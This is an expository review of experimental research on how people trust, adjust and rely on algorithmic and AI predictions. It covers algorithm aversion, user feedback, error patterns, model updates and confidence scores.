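People accept an imperfect model far more readily if they can change its forecasts a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a working paper that led to a 2018 journal article, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suspected that people dislike being unable to intervene when they think a model is wrong about a case. In the first of four studies, 288 people in a laboratory forecast the percentile scores of twenty real high-school students on a mathematics test. Everyone read that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

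One group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered forecasts, and only 32% chose the model. In another group, people who chose the model could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. A further group could change ten of the model's twenty forecasts by any amount, and 73% chose the model.

A larger Mechanical Turk study of 1,040 people, also using the airline task, gave similar results. In that study, 47% of participants chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, 75% when they could move each forecast by up to five ranks, and 77% when they could overrule ten of them.

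The amount of control made surprisingly little difference. In the third study, 816 people returned to the mathematics scores with different limits:

| Largest change allowed | Share choosing the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

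Changing a forecast by two percentiles does little to correct an error of 17.5 percentiles. People apparently valued having some say in the forecast, whether or not they could correct a serious error.

Using the model more did not always make people's forecasts more accurate. People who could adjust every forecast by a limited amount were more accurate than those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, although the improvement in the airline study was not statistically significant. People who could change ten airline forecasts by any amount were no more accurate than those who could change none, because some of them made large changes that made the forecasts worse.

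A tight limit suits tasks like these, in which people have no information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite 2009 work by Robert Fildes and others, in which supply-chain forecasters reduced errors by making large changes to a model's forecasts but not by making small ones. A two-percentile limit would have blocked those large changes.

Participants in these three studies knew the model's average error but had not seen it make a mistake. Knowing the average error may be enough to discourage people from using a model. In the airline task, 47% chose an unchangeable model after reading that it was off by 4.3 ranks on average, while 66% chose one in Logg and colleagues' experiment, which gave no error figure. The comparison is rough because the number of forecasts and the bonuses also differed.

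In the fourth study, 818 people had to use the model for ten forecasts, either unchanged, with changes of up to 10 percentiles, or with any changes they liked. They then learned the average error of those forecasts. People who had used the model unchanged became less satisfied with the method and less confident in it, but those who had been able to make changes did not, even though their forecasts were no better.

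Everyone then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to make changes, 30% handed the task entirely to the model, compared with 12% of the others. Having some control at the start therefore made people more willing to give it up later, at least within one short session where the only feedback was a total score.

### Asking people to correct a model

Many systems ask users to correct errors so that developers can retrain the model on the corrections. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that asking for this feedback lowered users' trust, even though people like being able to adjust forecasts.

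The researchers showed 153 Mechanical Turk workers ninety photographs in three rounds of thirty. Boxes marked where a system had supposedly detected human faces, though the researchers had drawn the boxes themselves. Eighteen of the photographs contained an error. In half the conditions, people only said whether each photograph was marked correctly, and were told that their answers would go to the researchers. In the other half, they also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and were told that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds.

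People who made corrections gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and rated it as less trustworthy than people who made none. The difference accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust, or a gap of a little under half a standard deviation between the two groups. It appeared whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that errors are easier to remember than the many photographs the system got right, because correcting an error takes time and effort.

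Only the people who made corrections believed that the system was learning, so the design could not separate the effect of correcting from the effect of that belief. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) separated the two. Its first experiment kept the system at 80% accuracy throughout and combined 2020 data with data from new participants, for a total of 107 participants. Some people corrected boxes and others only judged them, and some in each group believed that the system was learning.

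Believing that the system was learning had no detectable effect. This is mild evidence against the 2015 aversion paper's suggestion that people might forgive models more if they thought models could learn, although these participants never saw the system improve. People who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse over time. They did not differ significantly from the others in trust, and the difference in their estimates of its accuracy fell just short of statistical significance.

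The paper's abstract nevertheless presents lower trust as a finding. With 107 people, the experiment had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a gap in trust as large as the 2020 one, so it neither confirms nor refutes that result. It also reused some of the same data, so it is not a fully independent check.

Two further experiments replaced the photographs with short passages from history and computer science textbooks. A simple word-based classifier decided which subject each passage came from, with 80% accuracy, and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants gave the system no feedback, some corrected its answer and rated the words, and some also chose a better list of words. Giving feedback had no detectable effect on trust or estimates of accuracy among either the 144 Mechanical Turk workers or the 94 computing students.

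Honeycutt and colleagues think the kind of feedback explains the difference. A face is either in the photograph or not, so drawing a box corrects an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best reveal a passage's subject, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the system their own way of thinking. This explanation would also fit the studies of adjustable forecasts, in which people used their judgement before they knew the right answer.

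The evidence for this explanation is indirect. No experiment varied subjectivity within one task, and the text system differed from the face detector in other ways, most importantly by giving reasons for its answers. The passages also had a definite right answer, and only the choice of words was open to opinion. The gap in trust was missing from the text experiments, but it was not significant in the 2026 photograph experiment either, so these results are weak support for a difference between the tasks.

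Whether or not they gave feedback, people who judged photographs thought the face detector got worse over the three rounds, and people who judged passages thought the text classifier got better. Neither system's accuracy changed. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that blatant errors lowered people's opinion of the face detector, while the lists of words gradually led readers to accept the text classifier's reasoning.

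### Does the kind of error matter?

A detection system can raise a false alarm, by reporting a face or a tumour that is not there, or it can miss one that is. Users probably react differently to these two errors. Someone who checks an alarm and finds nothing learns at once that the system was wrong, but a miss may go unnoticed unless the person examines the case anyway. Frequent false alarms give people a reason to ignore warnings, while people who know of misses have reason to check cases that the system has passed as clear.

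The face-detection experiments can't show whether false alarms or misses damage trust more. The photographs included about as many false alarms as misses, and participants had to inspect every photograph, which made both kinds of error easy to see.

Harris, Capiola and colleagues asked in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025) whether people mind an error more when a model fails at the job it was trained for than when it meets something outside its training. In the study, 130 Mechanical Turk workers supervised an image classifier trained on cats and dogs. In each round they had eighteen seconds to check fifteen pictures and override any mistakes, and they lost 25 cents of their bonus for every picture left wrong.

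Every participant saw the model get five of the fifteen pictures wrong and mark those five as low-confidence. Some saw it mistake cats for dogs or dogs for cats. Others had read that it could recognise only cats and dogs, and saw it label squirrels and other small mammals as one or the other.

The two groups did not differ detectably in how well they thought the model performed or how willing they said they were to rely on it. Those who saw the squirrel errors felt they better understood how the model worked. They also overrode the model faster but corrected fewer errors, so a clearer idea of why it failed did not make them better supervisors. The study could detect only medium or larger differences, and because the model flagged all its errors, the results may not hold for errors it doesn't flag.

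### Does trust recover?

The 2020 face-detection experiment offers an indirect test of whether a run of good results restores trust. For some participants, the system was right on 70% of photographs in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. For others, the order was reversed. If good results restored trust, people whose system had improved should have ended up trusting it more than people whose system had declined.

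People noticed the change, and those who saw an improvement rated it as one. But their final trust did not differ detectably from that of people who saw a decline or no change. All had seen the same eighteen errors, so trust may have depended more on the total number of errors than on when they came.

That conclusion is tentative. Only about fifty people saw each pattern, too few to rule out a modest difference. Early errors may leave a lasting bad impression, while late ones are fresh in people's minds when they fill in the questionnaire, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Even the last round of the improving system contained three errors, so nobody saw a long run without mistakes.

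The aversion studies cannot answer the question either. Participants chose between the model and a human only once, soon after practice, and got no feedback on later forecasts before the study ended. In the third speed-dating experiment, a poor early record made people less willing to follow the model's advice even after the advice improved. But they could not see the right answers to the later cases, so they had little way of knowing that the model now deserved more trust.

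## Does it matter how a model's errors are spread across cases?

Two models with the same average accuracy can distribute their errors differently. A model that forecasts numbers may make errors of about the same size, or mostly tiny errors and a few huge ones. A model that sorts cases into categories may make errors on all kinds of cases or mainly on one kind. People tend to prefer forecasts that are often exactly right, even if some are far off. They also work better with a model whose errors follow a simple pattern they can learn. It is less clear whether they avoid a model because it fails on tasks that humans find easy.

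### Often right or never far wrong

Suppose forecasting method A is always off by 3, while method B is exactly right half the time and off by 8 otherwise. A has the lower average error, at 3 compared with 4 for B. Averaging counts an increase in error from 0 to 1 as no worse than an increase from 7 to 8, but many people would disagree. A penalty function assigns each size of error a number for how bad it is, and the better method is the one with the lower average penalty.

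| Penalty for an error of size e | Average for A | Average for B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 3 | 4 | A |
| √e | 1.73 | 1.41 | B |
| e² | 9 | 32 | A |

Under the square-root penalty, the first unit of error adds 1 to the penalty and the eighth adds only 0.18. Psychologists call this pattern diminishing sensitivity to error. Under the squared penalty, the first unit adds 1 and the eighth adds 15. All three penalties raise the error to some power, and B has the lower penalty whenever that power is below about 0.71. As the power approaches zero, all misses count the same, so only the number of exact predictions matters.

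Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, found in nine studies with 4,820 people that each additional unit of error matters less to people as the error grows. They used this diminishing sensitivity to explain some algorithm aversion. In an unpredictable field such as investing, even the best possible algorithm is seldom exactly right. Human forecasts are worse on average but vary more, so people may think they offer a better chance of a near-perfect answer.

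Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, describes several of the experiments. When researchers made a task less predictable, participants became more likely to choose their own forecasts over those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. In another experiment, people paid more to upgrade to a model with a higher chance of perfection than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

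Uncertainty also makes an algorithm's advantage feel smaller. Suppose an algorithm is off by 1 and a person by 3. Under the square-root penalty, their penalties differ by 0.73. If the task becomes so noisy that they are off by 11 and 13, the algorithm is still two units better, but the penalties differ by only 0.29.

This explanation doesn't account for all algorithm aversion. In one of the 2015 airline studies, people who had watched the model were less willing to bet on it even when they thought it had a better chance than they did of making a perfect forecast.

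### Choosing between models with money at stake

*Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reported sixteen further studies. In one, 250 people saw how many spotted petals earlier flowers in a garden had. The average was 3.2, the median 4 and the most common number 5. Three models each predicted a different one of these values for the next flower. Most participants (61%) chose the model that predicted 5, while 26% chose the one that predicted 4 and 13% chose the one that predicted 3.2.

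The best prediction depends on how errors are penalised. The average minimises squared error, the median minimises the average size of the error, and the most common value is most likely to be exactly right. Developers often train forecasting models to minimise squared error, which leads the models to predict the average, the option that the fewest participants wanted.

Four of the studies, each with about 500 participants from Mechanical Turk, paid people according to the forecasts they chose. In the first three, participants saw nine or ten past forecasts from two models, with the right answers, and picked one model for a further forecast that set their bonus. In Study 3d, participants made twenty forecasts themselves and saw one model's forecasts alongside the right answers, then chose between that model and themselves.

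| Study | Model that was exactly right more often | Other model | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | Right 8 times in 9, off by 9 once (average error 1.0) | Off by 1 eight times and by 8 once (1.8) | 87% chose the first |
| 3b | Right 6 times in 9, otherwise off by 3, 7 or 11 (2.3) | Never right, off by 1 to 7 (3.2) | 87% chose the first |
| 3c | Right 2 times in 10, otherwise off by 4 or 8 (4.8) | Always off by 1 (1.0) | 92% chose the second |
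| 3d | Right half the time, otherwise off by 2 (1.0) | Always off by 1 (1.0) | 51% used the first model instead of their own forecast, 36% the second |

In Study 3b, the bonus fell with the square of the error, so the less popular model had a higher average bonus, about $1.07 compared with $1.01. In the other studies, both models had the same expected bonus.

Studies 3a and 3b show that most people don't judge errors by their squares. They are weaker evidence of diminishing sensitivity, because the popular model also had the smaller average error, so someone who minded every unit of error equally would have made the same choice. Study 3d is a better test because its two models had the same average error. More people used the one that was sometimes exactly right. Dietvorst got the same result in a follow-up where people chose between two models. Still, about half the participants in Study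 3d turned down even the more popular model. Only 11 of all 501 participants had outperformed the model they saw during practice.

Study 3c shows that few people care only about exact hits. Most people chose the model that was always off by 1, which is better if the penalty is the error raised to a power above 0.128. In the flower study, most people chose a prediction of 5, which is best only if that power is below 0.224. A single penalty function of this kind can therefore explain both choices only if its power is in the very narrow range between 0.128 and 0.224.

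It seems more likely that how much people penalize an error depends on the task. When people rated how happy they would be with various flower forecasts, a forecast that was off by one scored 2.30 points lower on a nine-point scale than an exact one, and each further unit of error lowered the rating by less than one point. When they imagined someone betting on the roll of a die, where a near miss still loses the bet, the first unit of error lowered the rating by 5.25 points and each later unit by at most 0.20.

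Dietvorst suggests that developers consider users' preferences when they choose a penalty function. In Study 3d, this would have raised people's earnings, because more of them would have used a model that outperformed them. But where one large error can do great harm, as with a drug dose, a model that users like better could be more dangerous. Dietvorst also acknowledges that people may weigh errors differently when they set a policy for many forecasts than when they choose a single forecast.

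### Learning where a model fails

A yes-or-no prediction is either right or wrong, so it matters which cases the model gets wrong. A model that predicts hospital readmissions might do well on most patients but badly on older ones with high blood pressure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong. A doctor who knows where this line falls can tell when to follow the model and when to override it.

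Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an error boundary. Mechanical Turk workers labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or not, with advice from a simulated AI called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button that always gave the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The game assigned the correct labels at random, so workers could learn to recognise where Marvin failed but not to do the task themselves.

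With these payoffs, a worker could make money only by learning something about the boundary. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, always accepting its answer earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object on average, the same as always computing. Someone who accepts only the right answers earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

Workers scored higher when a single rule, such as "red squares", covered all of Marvin's errors than when there were two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, which meant more possible rules to consider. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to avoid small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant.

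The boundary also has to be predictable. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on others, workers still got better with practice. Workers hardly improved when Marvin also failed on 15% of the objects that did not fit the rule, and only about half made the right decision.

Some of those workers may just have been cautious. Accepting Marvin's answer on an object that did not fit the rule had earned a guaranteed 4 cents. With a 15% chance of error, it earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so workers had much less to gain from learning the rule.

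The samples were also small, with 25 workers per condition. To remove spam, the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, which may have excluded people who tried to learn the boundary and failed. The results could therefore overstate how easily people learn such a boundary.

People who know a model's weaknesses can also work around them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted faults in an AI that played a combat game. One fault made its units stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom-left part of the map while the player had an odd number of soldiers. Participants who understood this could lure enemies out of that area and keep using the AI. The paper suggests that people may do better with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable but unpredictable one, and the assembly-line results support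 this.

### When an update moves the boundary

A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases where users have learned to rely on it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose readmission model is 95% accurate and reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps following its advice on them. The paper measures how well an update preserves what users have learned:

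compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

In a test of model updates, workers played 150 rounds of the assembly-line game, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the first 75. For one group, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers scored higher than they would have with no update. For another group, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. These workers scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn which objects Marvin got wrong.

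The payoffs made this result likely. Someone who knew the boundary perfectly would earn 3.4 cents per object after the update instead of 3.2, a gain of 15 cents over 75 rounds. Accepting one wrong answer cost 16 cents, more than that entire gain. A larger improvement in accuracy, a smaller penalty for errors or more time with the new version could make even a disruptive update worthwhile.

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new versions performed better in every case but kept only 40% to 76% of the old versions' right answers. If a new version loses 60% of those answers, it can still be more accurate only if the old one was right on at most 62.5% of cases. Updating a model that already works well would therefore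 probably cause less disruption.

Developers can reduce the disruption by adding a term to the quantity that training tries to minimise, known as the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises new errors compared with errors the old version also made. In tests on the same three kinds of prediction, developers could gain some compatibility without reducing predictive performance much, but high compatibility could reduce it much more.

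### Are failures on easy tasks worse?

Users see only a few of a model's errors and have to guess where else it will fail. One natural guess is that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They tested it with school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT 3.5, now several generations old, got 82% right and the average person 67%. How hard people found a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT solved it.

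The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's performance nevertheless expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. For every extra 10% of people who failed a problem, they lowered ChatGPT's expected chance of success by about 3 percentage points. Another 222 participants, who predicted a randomly chosen person's performance, lowered that person's expected chance by about 6.5 points. Seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem also reduced people's expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

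These beliefs can affect how people use a model. In another experiment, participants assigned sixty problems to an AI or to humans and saw whether each answer was right. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both easy and hard problems, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". People who saw it succeed on hard problems apparently assumed it was better than humans at easy ones too.

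Dreyfuss and Raux also showed about 900 current or expectant parents mistakes by a real parenting chatbot. The answers were all equally useless, but some were further from what a person might have said. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get an answer about where to install one or, more strangely, about baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others.

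A different kind of model gave similar results for perceived accuracy. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed people the output of made-up classifiers that sorted sentences by topic. Among the three classifiers that were 73% accurate, people's estimates of accuracy were lowest for the one that made its errors on easy sentences and highest for the one that made them on sentences where either topic was plausible. People may not have recognised errors on those ambiguous sentences.

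An experiment with a generative tool did not find a clear effect on behaviour. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten diagrams that an AI tool had drawn from written instructions. One, three or five of the diagrams were wrong, either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

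People bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw errors on hard ones (25 cents, p = 0.161). However, in a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them significantly more than errors on hard ones did.

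This is only weak evidence that task difficulty doesn't matter. Even the number of errors had little effect on bids. If people had expected the tool to keep the success rate they had seen, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, but their bids fell by only 6 cents. The data are also consistent with difficulty changing bids by about 3 cents, as much as going from one error to three did. The new diagrams also ranged from easy to hard, so someone who had learned where the tool failed might have bid less on some and more on others, leaving the average unchanged.

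Even if people do project human difficulty onto AI, we should still expect little difference, because those who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones, which should have impressed them. Suppose a strong tool succeeds 80% of the time on an easy task and 50% on a hard one, while a weak tool succeeds 50% and 20% of the time. The table shows how likely each tool is to produce various results.

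| Result | Strong tool | Weak tool |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 20% | 50% |
| Fails a hard task | 50% | 80% |
| Fails an easy task and passes a hard one | 10% | 10% |
| Passes an easy task and fails a hard one | 40% | 40% |

A single failure is stronger evidence that a tool is the weak one if the task was easy. But once people have seen the tool succeed at one task and fail the other, that result is equally likely from either tool, whichever task it failed. In the Rasch model, a standard way of scoring tests, it never matters which task was failed, because only the number of correct answers matters for estimating ability when everyone takes the same test. Real tasks won't fit this model exactly, but it shows how the 2026 result could be consistent with the earlier ones. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants changed their expectations after seeing a single result, and the parents saw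 only mistakes.

Participants in the 2026 experiment did generalise from the errors they saw, since they bid less on new diagrams after seeing more errors. But the experiment suggests that failing at an easy task may do little extra harm to reliance when people have also seen the tool succeed at harder ones.

Anthis and colleagues propose that reliance depends on how clearly users can see where a tool will fail. People rely on calculators, for example, which do arithmetic very well and nothing else. In the diagram experiment, the errors formed a fairly obvious pattern whether they fell on easy or hard tasks. The researchers suggest repeating it with random or hard-to-predict errors, which they expect would reduce reliance more. The assembly-line game gives some support for this, since workers struggled most when Marvin's errors could occur anywhere.

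People may also generalise from one AI system's errors to other AI systems. In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) found that people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they thought AI was inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. The experiments measured people's perceptions, not whether they stopped using the other systems.

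## What do people do when a model says how sure it is?

People believe a prediction more when it comes with a high confidence score, but they don't reliably follow it more. They seem to respond most when scores vary from case to case, which lets them compare a confident prediction with a doubtful one. Even then, their decisions have seldom improved in experiments, often because they were no better than the model at judging the doubtful cases. People respond strongly when a language model expresses doubt in words, but the wording is often a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

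### What a confidence score means

Accuracy describes a whole set of predictions, while a confidence score is the model's estimate of the chance that one prediction is correct. A model that is 83% accurate overall may give one prediction a score near 100% and the next a score close to chance. People can read these scores as actual probabilities only if the scores are calibrated. Under the usual definition, given in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a calibrated model is correct 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%.

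A single prediction can't reveal whether a model is calibrated, because it is simply right or wrong. Researchers therefore sort many predictions into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group × |average score − accuracy|)

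A model that gives every prediction the same score can be perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which predictions are doubtful. The ability to show this is called discrimination. Researchers measure it with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for scores that carry no information and 1 for scores that separate right from wrong predictions perfectly.

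Suppose three models make the same 100 predictions but give them different confidence scores. Each model is right on 57 of the first 60 cases and 26 of the other 40, so each is 83% accurate. A person who would be right on 75% of the cases in each group without a model follows the model whenever its confidence score is above 75%.

| Model | Score on 60 cases | Score on 40 cases | Calibration error | AUC | Right answers with the person |
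|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 95% | 65% | 0 | 0.76 | 87 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% | 12.4 points | 0.76 | 83 |
| Same score every time | 83% | 83% | 0 | 0.50 | 83 |

Only the calibrated model's scores help. The person follows it on the first 60 cases, getting 57 right, and overrides it on the other 40, getting 30 right, for a total of 87. The overconfident model ranks the cases equally well, but its scores never fall low enough for the person to override it. The benefit also depends on the person's own accuracy. Someone who is right on only 60% of the 40 doubtful cases would get 24 right, two fewer than the model.

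### Confidence scores beside accuracy figures

Rechkemmer and Yin added confidence scores to the speed-dating task from the earlier experiments on stated and observed accuracy. Their 1,224 participants, American Mechanical Turk workers, followed much the same procedure as before, with feedback only at the halfway point. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of eight groups, which combined two levels of three factors:

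- Confidence: the scores were between 0.5 and 0.8 on every date, or between 0.8 and 1.
- Stated accuracy: people read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate in testing.
- Observed accuracy: the model was right on 55% or 95% of the first twenty dates.

Participants also estimated the chance that each prediction was correct, and at the end they rated their trust in the model from 1 to 10. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were correct.

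The results are in Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.72 means about 76% of the higher group are above the lower group's average. With a d of 0.15 the share is 56%, and with no effect it is 50%. The table gives the effect of each factor's higher level, with 95% intervals for switching.

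| Stage | Factor | Belief that predictions were right | Switch fraction | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback, 55% accurate model | Confidence | 0.72 | 0.15 (−0.01 to 0.31) | 0.00 |
| | Stated accuracy | 0.26 | 0.17 (0.01 to 0.34) | 0.37 |
| Before feedback, 95% accurate model | Confidence | 0.47 | 0.06 (−0.10 to 0.22) | 0.01 |
| | Stated accuracy | 0.29 | 0.30 (0.14 to 0.47) | 0.21 |
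| After feedback, all groups | Confidence | 0.56 | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) | 0.02 |
| | Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.31) | 0.10 |
| | Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.75 (0.63 to 0.88) | 0.77 |

High confidence scores clearly made people think the predictions were more likely to be right. In the groups whose model was 55% accurate, this belief rose by 7.2 percentage points. That is small compared with the difference in the scores, which was about 25 points if they averaged near the middle of each range. Some of the rise may be an artefact. Rechkemmer and Yin point out that people gave their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale as the score they had just seen, so they may have used the score as a starting point.

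The effect of confidence on switching is harder to judge. Before feedback, in the groups with the 55% accurate model, a higher stated accuracy raised switching by 5.5 points (d = 0.17), so the effect of confidence (d = 0.15) must have been nearly 5 points. Both intervals have an end close to zero, though only one includes it, so these groups provide no evidence that stated accuracy matters more than confidence. That evidence comes from the groups with the 95% accurate model, and from the second half, when confidence had almost no effect on switching and the model's record had a large one.

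The second half also gives evidence on whether a bad record cancels out a good test figure, which the original speed-dating experiments left open. Here, people switched more when the stated accuracy was higher, but only if they had learned that the model was right on 95% of the first twenty dates.

Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. They also suggest that people may switch to a model's prediction only once their belief in it passes some threshold, so a modest rise in belief often doesn't change their decision.

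The design also gave people good reasons to disregard the scores. Some participants saw scores of at least 80% on every date and then learned that the model had been right on 55% of them. Others saw scores no higher than 80% from a model that turned out to be right 95% of the time. Low scores were also rarely a reason to reject the advice. People's own first answers were right only 54% of the time in the first half and 63% in the second, so a calibrated score of 65% would still have meant that the model was more likely to be right than they were.

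### Scores that vary from case to case

An earlier experiment found that people did follow confident predictions more. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict incomes with help from a model whose confidence ranged over five levels. They told participants that the score was the number of times out of ten the model would be right, and showed them the correct answer after every case. Showing the score made people switch to the model's answer more often when the score was above 80%, but not when it was lower.

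This 80% threshold alone can't reconcile the two studies. Rechkemmer and Yin split their groups at exactly 80%, so if people simply followed any prediction scored above that, the high-confidence groups should have switched far more often than the others.

A better explanation may be that Zhang and colleagues varied confidence within one model, while Rechkemmer and Yin varied it between models. Someone who sees a model give 0.95 on one case and 0.55 on the next can tell which prediction deserves more caution. If the scores they see only range from 0.5 to 0.8, they have no way to know whether 0.7 is low for that model. When a model's confidence is always high, its scores are in effect a general claim about its accuracy, and Rechkemmer and Yin's participants had better evidence of that accuracy.

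Comparing the same person's choices at different scores also makes an effect easier to detect, because it removes the large differences in how willing people are to take advice. For example, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 210 participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. The gap was only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but it accounted for 12% of the variation that remained after setting aside stable differences between people. This result is about how confident people felt, not whether they followed the advice.

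Other differences between the two studies could also explain the results. Zhang and colleagues' participants got feedback after every case, so they could learn whether high scores went with right answers, whereas the speed-dating participants got only a total. Rechkemmer and Yin think confidence may matter more when people are not also shown an accuracy figure. Randomly assigning people to constant or varying scores from otherwise identical models would settle the question. An easier first step would be to check in the speed-dating data whether the same person switched more often at 0.95 than at 0.82.

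Zhang and colleagues found that participants followed a model's predictions more when its confidence was high, but this did not make them more accurate. They concluded that people also need knowledge the model lacks, so that they can correct its errors. Knowing when the model's confidence is low doesn't help people who find the same cases difficult.

### Showing a range of possible values

A model that predicts a number can show its uncertainty as a curve over possible values, with a wider curve meaning more uncertainty. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, tested such curves with 95 people, mostly students and researchers. Participants estimated the monthly rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a simple model's prediction.

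One group saw only the predicted rent. The others also saw a curve centred on that rent. The researchers had drawn the curve by hand, and it was narrow (a standard deviation of $80), wide ($250), lopsided, or split into two peaks with almost nothing between them.

How much the curve should matter depends on how good the person's own estimate is. If the person's errors and the model's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight of advice is:

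weight of advice = (person's standard deviation)² / ((person's standard deviation)² + (model's standard deviation)²)

Someone whose own estimates have a standard deviation of $400 should give the model a weight of 0.96 when the curve is narrow and 0.72 when it is wide.

People who saw the narrow curve ended up closest to the model's prediction. But those who saw the wide or two-peaked curve ended up at least as close to it as those who saw no curve. McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty of any kind persuades people to agree with a model. Perhaps a detailed graph makes a prediction look more scientific, even when it shows that the model is unsure.

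The evidence for this is weak. Each group had only about nineteen people, the overall difference in final estimates was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and the groups did not differ detectably in how far people moved from their first estimates. The study also can't show whether agreeing was a mistake, because the apartments were hypothetical and the researchers used the model's own predictions as the "true" rents when they awarded bonuses. Even with the two-peaked curve, the midpoint was a reasonable answer. It was unlikely to be exactly right, but no other estimate had a lower average error.

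Participants who knew the area from living in or near Cambridge started with estimates closer to the model's predictions, and changed their estimates less than other participants did. Both groups' final estimates were about equally close to the predictions.

### Who makes use of the information?

Confidence scores are probabilities, and many people find probabilities hard to use. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) tested 175 adults, recruited through email lists and social media, on mathematics, logic and machine learning. Participants then did two visual tasks: telling apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and judging which of two photographs contained more people. They received advice from real neural networks, half of it wrong, and short videos explained each network and its individual predictions.

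The animal task included wrong answers that the network gave with very low confidence. The network could recognise 1,000 kinds of object, so it could assign low and nearly equal probabilities to both animals. Participants rejected 28% of these doubtful wrong answers, 15% of the wrong answers that looked normal and 9% of the right ones. They were therefore more suspicious of the doubtful answers, but still accepted nearly three-quarters of them. Without advice, they got 59% of the animal questions right.

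After watching the video that displayed the network's probabilities, people who scored above half on mathematics and logic rejected the doubtful wrong answers more often, while those with lower scores rejected them less often. Mathematical skill seemed to matter at least as much as knowledge of machine learning. This may be because people who can't interpret the probabilities take them as a sign that the system is sophisticated.

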